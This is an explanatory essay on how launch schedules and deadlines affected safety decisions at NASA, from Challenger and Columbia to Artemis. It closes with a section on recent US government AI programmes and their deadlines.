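The cold affected all six field joints, but the fit of the metal parts may explain why this one leaked. If the tang and clevis are very close, they squash the O-ring so flat that it fills its groove, and the gas cannot get behind it to push it into place. A warm ring soon springs back enough to let the gas in, but a cold one may stay flat while the gap opens. The average gap in this joint was only 0.004 inches (a tenth of a millimetre), and when workers assembled it seven weeks before the launch, the fit was tightest close to where it later burned through. In tests after the accident, O-rings with a gap of 0.010 inches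 sealed at 25°F and let only a little gas past. Those with a gap of 0.004 inches did not seal at that temperature, and did not consistently keep all the gas in until it reached 55°F.

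## The dispute over why Challenger was launched

Investigators agreed within months that a joint in Challenger's right booster had failed, and that Thiokol's engineers had warned about it. Investigators and later scholars have disagreed about why the managers who heard the warning went ahead with the launch, and how much the flight schedule influenced their decision.

### Communication or judgement

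The Rogers Commission blamed the way NASA made the decision. It thought senior officials would probably have waited if the engineers' objections had reached them. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that NASA's procedures did not require every level of management to consider a waiver. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

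The commission discussed the flight rate in a separate chapter, and more cautiously. It wrote that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns", and that managers may have forgotten the shuttle was still experimental. Most of its examples were about training, spare parts and cargo. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson, said his staff had often complained to headquarters about late changes of cargo and crew, but the political advantages had outweighed their objections. His testimony shows that NASA put politics ahead of its engineers' convenience, but it did not concern the boosters.

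The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) accepted most of the commission's findings but disagreed about the main cause, which the committee thought was poor technical judgement over several years by senior people at NASA and its contractors. Plenty of information about the joint had been available, including the briefing at headquarters in August 1985. Nobody had suggested grounding the shuttle, and NASA had kept flying while it followed a 27-month plan to correct the fault. The committee agreed that Marshall should have told senior managers about the conference call with Thiokol, but saw no evidence that this would have changed the outcome.

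If the commission was right, better reporting could have stopped the launch without any change to the flight rate. But if the committee was right, NASA's leaders had already passed up several chances to act, and the schedule may well have been the reason. The committee overstated its case when it wrote that the information had gone to all levels of shuttle management. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, told the commission that headquarters and Marshall had held the 1985 reviews without his office.

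### The promise of 24 flights a year

The House committee was much more definite than the commission about the role of pressure. It found that NASA's drive for 24 flights a year contributed directly to unsafe launch operations. It also blamed the White House and Congress, including the committee itself, for demanding reliable launches at internationally competitive prices without appreciating how this affected safety.

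NASA wanted frequent flights to spread the shuttle's fixed costs, which the committee put at about $1.2 billion a year. Each flight added about $60 million, so at nine flights a year the average cost was about $193 million a flight. At 24 flights a year, the average would fall to $110 million, which would let NASA charge customers less. But the total bill would rise from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion.

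NASA never came close to its forecasts:

| Fiscal year | Flights predicted in 1976 | Flights planned in August 1983 | Flights made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 1985 | 58 | 12 | 8 |

Managers were under pressure to catch up because they had fallen so far short of their targets. But they had missed those targets year after year and kept their programme, so they had little reason to think another delay would be disastrous for it. They had already postponed Challenger several times that month.

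The committee's best example of a dangerous schedule comes from the previous shuttle flight. On 6 January 1986, launch crews accidentally drained about eight tonnes of liquid oxygen from the external tank minutes before the planned lift-off. The operators had been at their consoles for eleven hours, on their third 12-hour night shift in a row. The countdown stopped with 31 seconds to go. If it had continued, the shuttle might not have reached orbit.

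On the boosters, the committee argued more generally that operating pressures had, without doubt, created an atmosphere that allowed the accident to happen. Without them, it wrote, NASA might have halted flights months earlier to redesign the joint, or could have stopped the launch the night before. The committee was admitting a fault of its own, since it had authorised the shuttle's budget and had taken successful flights as a sign that all was well. One of its members was Bill Nelson, the congressman whom NASA had added to the previous flight's crew at two months' notice. The committee's argument is plausible, but it could not name anyone who had proposed a halt and been turned down because of the schedule.

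### The rumour of a White House order

After the accident, press reports suggested that someone outside NASA had insisted on the launch. In one version, the White House wanted the crew to speak live to President Reagan during his State of the Union address, scheduled for the evening of the launch.

The Rogers Commission questioned everyone who had played a key part in the decision, and all of them denied under oath that there had been outside pressure. People with smaller parts said the same in sworn statements. The officer who planned the crew's activities said that the astronauts were to make three live broadcasts, none connected with the speech.

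NASA also scheduled no broadcasts in the first 48 hours of a flight, to give the crew time to adjust. Under that rule, the shuttle had to launch by the 26th for a conversation on the evening of 28 January. The rumour therefore does little to explain why managers would insist on launching on the morning of the 28th.

Reagan had appointed the commission, so it was not fully independent of the White House. But the House committee, which had a Democratic majority and access to all the commission's files, held ten hearings of its own. In its conclusions, it criticised the administration's launch policy but did not allege that anyone had ordered the launch. A private telephone call might have left no record, but the commission found no witness to one.

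### Did the managers break any rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She had started out believing that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she changed her mind about halfway through a year spent on some 5,000 pages of testimony. Actions she had taken for violations turned out to be consistent with NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, may look like a breach to an outsider, but NASA's procedures allowed it.

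Her explanation is what she calls the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a fault as normal because earlier flights survived it. As she explained in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, nobody could watch an O-ring in flight, so engineers had to wait for the boosters to come back, work out what had gone wrong and try to fix it. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the fix seemed to have worked, and damage that nobody had originally expected became an acceptable risk.

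In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan contrasted this account with the theory of the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks a rule after weighing the likely gain against the likely punishment. She argued that people usually make sensible choices given their situation, but the organisation's structure, culture and history limit what they notice and which options they consider. Threatening such people with punishment does little good, because they do not think they are doing anything wrong.

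Vaughan argues that production pressure, including the schedule, contributed to normalization, along with poor communication and workplace culture. In her account, this pressure influenced what NASA's staff came to regard as normal over the years, but nobody deliberately traded safety for time on the evening before the launch.

Aldrich's testimony to the commission supports her. When he reviewed the anomaly reports Marshall had sent his office, he found none on O-ring erosion. Marshall had stopped counting erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight did not include it.

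Her claim that managers kept to the rules is more doubtful. The House committee thought Stanley Reinartz, who had decided not to tell Aldrich about Thiokol's concerns, might have violated NASA's directive on flight readiness reviews. Aldrich said the programme's requirements clearly required critical problems to be reported to him. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, thought this one had already been settled at his level. Who was right depends on whether the problem was still critical after Thiokol changed its recommendation, and under the rules, that judgement belonged to the people who had just argued for launching.

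Normalization also explains the decision to keep flying better than it explains this particular launch. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol seal engineer, had accepted some damage too. He testified that laboratory tests had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions, meaning those of earlier flights. Challenger's joints were going to be more than 20°F colder than those on any previous flight. The engineers and managers had seen the same seal damage over the years, but only the engineers thought the cold took them outside their experience.

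### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly had given the commission a different explanation ten years before Vaughan's book. He said that when the engineers objected, NASA changed what they had to prove. He quoted a colleague who described the conference call as a meeting where the aim was to launch, and where the engineers had to show beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was unsafe. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who changed his mind, described the same reversal. He said Marshall had always made the company defend its readiness to fly, but that evening he found himself looking for proof that the motor would fail, and there was none.

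The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved the joints would fail. Five of the six field joints held, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the cold would make them all fail. Boisjoly could at most have shown that the cold made failure more likely, and he had no figures for how much.

George Hardy of Marshall remembered the call differently. He testified that the questions were penetrating, that everyone was free to speak, and that the discussion was like many held before earlier flights. Vaughan's account is closer to Hardy's, because she holds that the engineers had too little data to persuade NASA.

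Both Hardy and Boisjoly may have described the call honestly. An engineer should question weak data, whichever conclusion the data support. But when the data cannot settle whether a launch is safe, a readiness review is supposed to stop it. Thiokol's managers instead treated the lack of proof as a reason to launch, so Boisjoly was right about the effect even if nobody at NASA intended it.

The reversal is not in itself evidence of schedule pressure, because a contractor may give way to an important customer who is in no hurry. When the commission asked Boisjoly where the pressure on his managers had come from, he mentioned NASA's comments and the tone of the meeting, but no date. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

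### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

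The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that a well-tested design might fail once in 50 flights, and that great care might reduce this to slightly less than 1 in 100. A shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the count were uncrewed, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that NASA was inconsistent in rejecting the record of earlier rockets while citing the past success of crewed flights.

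Engineers did not all agree with one another. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected these estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Small risks add up over many flights. If each flight has a 1 per cent chance of a loss, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000.

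This calculation assumes that every flight is equally risky, although Challenger's cold launch was almost certainly riskier than most. It still shows that NASA's record should have given it little comfort. Even at the engineers' figure of a 1 per cent risk per flight, there was a 79 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all go well. At the planned rate of 24 flights a year, NASA would have lost a shuttle about once every four years, even if hurrying made no single flight riskier.

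Feynman also thought the schedule made individual flights more dangerous. When engineering work could not keep up, he wrote, managers altered the safety criteria "so that flights may still be certified in time". For example, NASA's original rule allowed an engine part to be used for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit for using the blades, although half that time would have been closer to the original rule. Challenger would have finished its flight with one engine very near the limit.

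He found no such decline in the group that wrote the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took any error found at that stage very seriously. The software group worked to the same launch dates and coped with constant changes of cargo. The tight schedule therefore did not lower standards everywhere in NASA. The software group probably kept its standards because it had testers whose job was to find fault.

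Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep the government's money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure. The second explanation fits Vaughan's account, and would mean that they did not think they were gambling.

### How much the schedule explains

The inquiries found nobody outside NASA who had demanded a launch on 28 January. NASA's own managers chose that date after wind stopped the attempt on the 27th. The political deadline was the promised flight rate, which NASA had proposed and the White House and Congress had supported.

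Thiokol's engineers gave unusually clear advice against launching with the joints below 53°F, and their advice reached Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy, who could have acted on it.

The main evidence that this objection was overruled because of the schedule is Mulloy's remark that NASA might have to wait until April. He was complaining about a permanent temperature limit rather than a one-day delay. That afternoon Thiokol had suggested waiting until midday or later, which would have barely delayed the programme. A permanent limit would have caused more trouble for an agency that planned to launch twice a month all year. But Mulloy also had technical arguments, which he might have made just as firmly without any pressure from the schedule.

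The schedule probably did more to keep the shuttle flying with a joint NASA knew was faulty. The best evidence is the disputed 1983 waiver, which NASA may have approved so that the next flight could go ahead. After that, nobody with the authority to ground the shuttle is on record as considering it. Robert Ebeling said that he wanted to stop shipping motors but that this never reached the right people.

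## NASA's schedules after Challenger: small missions, Columbia and Artemis

NASA flew no shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. Engineers redesigned the booster joint and tested the new version, and the next crew launched on 29 September 1988. The halt was a year longer than the one after the Apollo fire, and this time NASA had no deadline like Kennedy's to meet.

The Rogers Commission told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources. President Reagan made this easier in August 1986 by announcing that NASA would stop launching private satellites. The Air Force and the intelligence agencies moved their satellites to other rockets. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle then flew 87 missions in almost 15 years, or about six a year. NASA had once promised 24 a year.

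NASA did less to change who could object. It moved shuttle management from Johnson to headquarters, where Apollo had been managed, so that project managers at the centres could not keep problems to themselves. The commission had also wanted a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

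During the 1990s NASA undid some of this. It moved the programme's management back to Johnson in 1996. The shuttle's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce fell from about 30,000 people in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. The administrator, Daniel Goldin, told staff at one centre in 1994 that the claim that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety was "a bunch of crap".

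The shuttle was still dangerous. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated its reliability at between 97 and 99 per cent. At 98 per cent, the chance of flying 34 missions in a row without a loss is about 50 per cent (0.98³⁴).

### Cheaper and faster spacecraft

Goldin also wanted NASA's robotic missions to be "faster, better, cheaper". NASA began to build many small spacecraft quickly, and some of them failed. With dozens of missions to compare, researchers could look for a statistical link between haste and failure, which is impossible with a single case such as the N1 or Challenger. Critics had already answered Goldin's slogan with "pick any two", according to *Evaluating Small Satellites* by Mosher, Bitten and colleagues, and pointed to satellites such as Lewis, which failed shortly after its launch in 1997.

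David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on space, presented the best-known study in May 2000. In *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment* (2001), Smart, Fryer and Born describe his method and their own attempt to repeat it at NASA's Goddard centre.

Bearden took more than 40 American missions launched between 1990 and 1999, about half of them from outside NASA. He ranked each spacecraft against the others on 21 features, such as its mass, power and data rate, and averaged the rankings into a complexity score C between 0 and 1. He then fitted curves for development time and cost:

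months = 20.4 × e^(1.24C)

cost in millions of 1997 dollars = 2.2 × e^(3.92C)

On these curves, the simplest spacecraft would take about 20 months and the most complex about 71. Bearden classed each mission as successful, impaired or failed. He concluded that complex missions were more likely to fail, and that a mission well below the curves might be too fast or too cheap for its complexity. Aviation Week covered this in an article titled *Aerospace Corp. finds formula for failure in faster-better-cheaper*.

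The evidence on time was weak. The cost curve accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the data, but the time curve for only 46 per cent. When Smart and colleagues repeated the analysis with slightly different data and 14 features, the figure for time fell to 7 per cent, or practically no relationship. Only half of the failed missions had less time or money than average for their complexity, about as many as expected by chance.

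Goddard's analysts also found that the complexity score mostly tracked the spacecraft's weight. The sample included small satellites designed to work for only hours or days. Removing the non-NASA missions made even the link between cost and complexity much weaker. Goddard built some of these small spacecraft itself, so its analysts had a reason to defend the policy, but they published enough of the data for readers to check their argument.

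These seven missions are from their data, with the development time that Bearden's curve gives for each:

| Spacecraft | Complexity | Actual months | Months on the curve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 18 | 71 | Succeeded |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 30 | 62 | Lost |
| NEAR, an asteroid probe | 0.89 | 36 | 62 | Succeeded |
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 30 | 53 | Lost |
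| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 36 | 51 | Succeeded |
| TRACE, a solar telescope | 0.55 | 24 | 40 | Succeeded |
| WIRE, an infrared telescope | 0.55 | 24 | 41 | Failed |

NASA built all seven much faster than the curve suggests, and four of them worked. Mars Global Surveyor had the least time for its complexity, but it carried spare instruments from an earlier probe, so NASA did not have to develop everything in those 18 months. TRACE and WIRE had almost the same score, time and cost, but TRACE observed the Sun for more than a decade, while WIRE lost its coolant within days of launch.

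### The Mars losses of 1999

The two lost Mars craft did the most to discredit Goldin's slogan. In September 1999 Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low over the planet and was destroyed. The builder's software gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software treated the numbers as newton-seconds and so underestimated each firing by a factor of about 4.5. Mars Polar Lander disappeared that December. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a false touchdown signal when its legs unfolded, which would have made the computer shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

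Both were ordinary engineering mistakes that more checking could have caught. An independent review found that the two missions were underfunded by at least 30 per cent. Their launch dates, budgets and scientific goals were all fixed, so managers who ran into trouble could only accept more risk. But neither craft was cheap for its complexity on Bearden's curve, which suggests that a general score of this kind is a poor guide to what a particular mission needs.

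A Mars launch date is hard to move because the next chance comes 26 months later. Planetary missions have failed more often than missions in Earth orbit, whose launches can often wait. *The effect of schedule constraints on the success of planetary missions*, a 2003 conference paper, suggested that fixed launch dates were one reason. Fixed dates may well contribute, but landing on Mars is also harder than orbiting the Earth.

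More money can partly make up for a short schedule. NASA built its two 2003 Mars rovers very quickly, but Bearden thought it had funded them adequately, according to The Space Review. Both landed safely and worked for years. In December 2008, NASA gave up a launch window and postponed the Curiosity rover by 26 months because important parts were not ready. Curiosity landed successfully in 2012.

### The date of 19 February 2004

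By then the shuttle programme had a new deadline, which came from the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and in 2001 NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that it could control the project. NASA planned to complete the station's American core with a module called Node 2, scheduled for launch on 19 February 2004.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the date had been realistic when NASA first approved it. Managers assumed they could postpone it if they had good reason. But a cost-saving limit of four shuttle flights a year to the station left little room for delays, and the flights had to go in a fixed order, so one late mission delayed all those after it. Technical problems grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002. To meet the date, NASA then had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

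Sean O'Keefe, who became NASA's administrator at the end of 2001, came from the White House budget office, where he had proposed the plan for the station. Every month the shuttle and station managers briefed him on how many days they had to spare before the launch of Node 2, usually devoting more than half of their slides to it. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004. Employees found it funny because they did not think they could make the date.

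The managers gained days by cutting some tests and inspections, doing more jobs at the same time and scheduling work over the holidays. They also planned to hire a third shift. In December 2002 they told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most likely launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the official target did not change. As with the N1, people were cutting tests to meet a date they no longer expected to meet.

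### Foam on the flight before

Pieces of insulating foam often came off the shuttle's external tank during launch. NASA's design rules forbade this, but the agency had come to treat the damage to the orbiters as something to repair between flights. The board called this normalization of deviance, the term Vaughan had used for the damaged O-rings.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam fell from the bipod, the fitting that joined the tank to the orbiter's nose, and dented a cover on one of the boosters. NASA had recorded every earlier bipod foam loss it knew of as an in-flight anomaly, a category for serious problems. This time the programme's control board only assigned someone to find the cause and a remedy, with a deadline after the next launch. It later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

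Managers discussed the foam at the flight readiness review for the November mission. Engineers from the tank project stated in a chart that foam had never been a "safety of flight" issue. Officials criticised the wording, and NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, asked for an assessment of the hazard. But they let the mission go ahead. It had to bring home a station crew nearing their 180-day limit in space, and a delay would also have put the Node 2 schedule at risk.

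This is the strongest evidence that the schedule affected the accident. Managers knew about the fault and had a rule that serious problems should be resolved before the next flight, but they also had two reasons not to stop. They put the fault in a category that let them continue. The board found no one who said they did this because of the date, and it concluded only that the schedule may have begun to influence such decisions.

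### Three requests for pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 on a 16-day science mission that did not include a visit to the International Space Station. About 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of bipod foam hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers reviewing the launch films noticed the impact the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the ascent, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the wing.

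Military telescopes and satellites could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and NASA staff made three separate requests for help:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the films, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, a manager at Johnson, on behalf of engineers assessing the damage.
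- Later that day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who jointly led the damage assessment, emailed the head of his engineering office and asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable cameras. On the morning of 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether they had a requirement for the pictures. They said no, but she did not ask the engineers who were analysing the impact. NASA cancelled the request about 90 minutes after making it.

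According to notes the board obtained, Ham said NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. She was also concerned that turning Columbia to show its wing would interrupt the experiments. None of the mission's managers had the security clearance to know what the military cameras could see.

The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. To do this they had to know how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. The Thiokol engineers had faced much the same problem in 1986. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

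Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. Researchers had tested it with debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times as large. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-shield tiles. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tiles' tougher inner layer. They also had less experience with the model than the colleagues in California who had previously run it.

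On 24 January the engineers reported that their analysis, which had large uncertainties, did not show a danger to the flight. The manager who summarised this for Ham's team mentioned the uncertainty briefly, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes left out the foam. At another meeting three days later, Rocha and other engineers agreed that the damage was not a danger, although most of them still wanted the pictures.

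Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February, killing Rick Husband, William McCool, Michael Anderson, David Brown, Kalpana Chawla, Laurel Clark and Ilan Ramon. The foam had made a hole in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, and hot gas got in through it during re-entry. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had discovered the hole early, and concluded that rushing the shuttle Atlantis into orbit to collect the crew would have been difficult but feasible.

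### What the board blamed on the schedule

The board that investigated the Columbia accident believed NASA's workers over its managers about schedule pressure. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the board, said that every manager denied there had been any, while every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the pressure from headquarters had "unquestionably affected Columbia". It said the commitment to the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions before the launch and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. The board did not name the date as the main cause. It thought NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and it also blamed budget cuts, poor communication and a safety organisation that asked too few questions.

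The board also wrote that managers worried mostly about how the foam would affect the schedule, and there is good evidence for this. Ham was to help manage the next launch, a station mission planned for March, and she spent much of her time on whether NASA could still justify flying it. On 21 January she looked up the argument managers had accepted in the autumn and told her superior that it "was lousy then and still is".

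But refusing the pictures seems unlikely to have protected the schedule, because Columbia was due back in ten days and technicians would then have seen any serious damage to the wing. Ham's question about the next flight makes more sense if she sincerely believed the crew were safe. Her remark that nothing could be done also suggests a motive other than the schedule, since she would have seen little use in the pictures.

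The White House and Congress wanted proof that NASA could keep to a plan, and O'Keefe's headquarters responded by setting a fixed date, 19 February 2004. The engineers' request was specific and reached Ham, though she later said she had not known it came from them. No document or witness in the board's account shows that she refused it because of the date. The date better explains why NASA was still launching tanks that shed foam.

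The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to match the flight schedule to its resources and to keep reviewing the risks that deadlines added. The Rogers Commission had made almost the same recommendation in 1986. According to observations written before the shuttle flew again in July 2005 and published by SpaceRef, NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 changes required before the next launch and neglected the organisation's older habits. A large piece of foam came off the tank on the July flight too. It missed the orbiter, but NASA grounded the shuttle for almost another year.

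### The Artemis II heat shield

Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, had a political deadline almost from the start. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts there by 2024. NASA did not fly its new Moon rocket and the Orion crew capsule together until November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission.

Orion returned safely, but its heat shield, which is meant to char and wear away gradually as it heats up, had lost charred material in more than a hundred places. Investigators concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The gas had time to build up because the capsule used a skip entry, in which it dips into the atmosphere, rises and then descends again.

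In January 2024 NASA postponed Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, from the end of that year to September 2025, partly because of the heat shield. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) describes the long investigation that followed. When it ended, NASA postponed the flight again, to 2026. It kept the shield it had already built for Artemis II and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere instead. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, NASA officials explained that a less pronounced skip would avoid the heating that had caused the damage. Howard Hu, who managed the Orion programme, still expected the shield to lose some material.

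Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, objected and wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first, according to Scientific American. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent team that reviewed the investigation. In a CNN report carried by the television station KQ2, he called the shield "deviant" and said NASA would not have chosen to give it to a crew, but he believed NASA understood the problem well enough to fly.

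Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, made the heat shield his first priority, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*. On 8 January 2026 he invited Camarda and Olivas to headquarters to hear from NASA's experts. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final, and that he himself was not allowed to present his case. A reporter's account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, is more favourable to Isaacman, but in it he also said at the start that he had reviewed the data and accepted the plan. He hoped the experts could ease the two men's concerns.

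Camarda's objection therefore reached the head of the agency, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections. Isaacman heard it after he had decided, so the meeting was a poor test of the decision. But by then NASA had spent years studying the damage and had brought in outside reviewers.

A new shield or another flight without a crew would probably have delayed Artemis II by more than a year. That gave NASA a strong reason to prefer a new path, but neither account of the meeting reports that Isaacman or his staff rejected Camarda's proposal because of the date. NASA also did not treat the launch date as fixed. It hoped to launch in early February 2026, but hydrogen leaked during a fuelling rehearsal. Workers replaced the seals, and after further trouble NASA moved the rocket back to its assembly building for repairs, as The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) reports.

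Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026. NASA officials said the mission's managers had agreed unanimously, according to the television station KEYT. Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew around the Moon and returned safely. Their safe return does not settle the argument with Camarda, because even a mission with a one in ten chance of disaster would usually succeed.

### The race with China

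NASA's plan for the landing has changed more than once. In January 2024 it expected to land astronauts on the Moon with Artemis III in September 2026. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit, where four astronauts will practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. The landing has moved to Artemis IV, in 2028. The change adds a test before NASA's most dangerous flight, much as Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit in March 1969.

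The 2028 date is political. President Trump set it in an order of December 2025, and 2028 is the last full year of his term. America's rival, China, plans to land its own astronauts before 2030. On 23 October 2026 Isaacman said the United States was in a "new space race", according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026). He said NASA would not compromise safety, but he wanted it to return to the pace of 1968 and 1969, when it went from Apollo 7 to the first landing in nine months.

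That comparison leaves out the twenty months before Apollo 7, when NASA flew no crews and rebuilt its spacecraft after the Apollo 1 fire. By October 1968 NASA had already flown the Saturn V twice and the lunar module once, all without crews. SpaceX and Blue Origin are still developing their Artemis landers.

In September 2026 Isaacman acknowledged that Artemis III had slipped about 90 days, to the summer of 2027. According to *Artemis III отстаёт на 90 дней* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the delay could leave only one opportunity to land in 2028, at the end of the year. In October NASA confirmed the summer plan but did not give a launch date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*).

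NASA has also avoided committing to one lander. It will choose once testing shows which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). This gives it some protection if one company falls behind. But if there is only one opportunity in 2028, a fault in the chosen lander that autumn would force managers to choose between repairing it and keeping the date.

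## Proposals for state-directed AI and the deadlines attached to them, 2024 to 2026

The rivalry with China behind NASA's 2028 landing date has also shaped American policy on artificial intelligence. Since late 2024 a congressional commission and the White House have each compared their plans for AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The commission proposed a state-directed AI programme, meaning one that puts development of the most capable AI under a government's ownership, command or binding priorities. The measures the government has taken give it only part of that control.

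### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, released its *2024 Report to Congress*. In the first of its 32 recommendations, all twelve members asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

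Private companies would still do the work. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre firms. The defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

The commissioners called for a race but set no target date, and in a race the deadline depends on how fast the rival seems to be moving. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare. The commissioners also warned that hardly anyone could now dissuade China's leader, Xi Jinping, from a dangerous decision, because his system left so few ways to dissent. Their recommendation for an American programme included no provision for dissent or safety testing.

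### The Genesis Mission

A year later President Trump ordered a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), dated 24 November, told the energy secretary to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research. Most of the tasks had deadlines, counted in days from the signature:

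| Time allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers available |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories where AI could direct robots |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
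| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president |

These round numbers look like an administrator's choice rather than an engineer's estimate, and Trump justified the effort by citing a race for technological dominance. But the order required the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform by August, and only if Congress provided the money.

The mission is also much narrower than the commission's proposal. It is meant to apply AI to fields such as fusion, semiconductors and biotechnology, and the Department of Energy hopes it will double the productivity of American research within a decade. Trump's order required cybersecurity and user vetting, but not tests of whether the models were safe. This could matter in biotechnology, where a model directing a robotic laboratory might make something harmful.

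### Speed against risk at the Pentagon

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, was more explicit about trading caution for speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told senior officers to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk.

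Hegseth announced seven projects, each of which had to give its users a first demonstration within six months. One would give three million staff access to leading commercial models, and another would develop AI agents to help with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Project managers had to report every month on how quickly they were deploying AI. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Any evaluation that takes longer would have to be finished after deployment or skipped.

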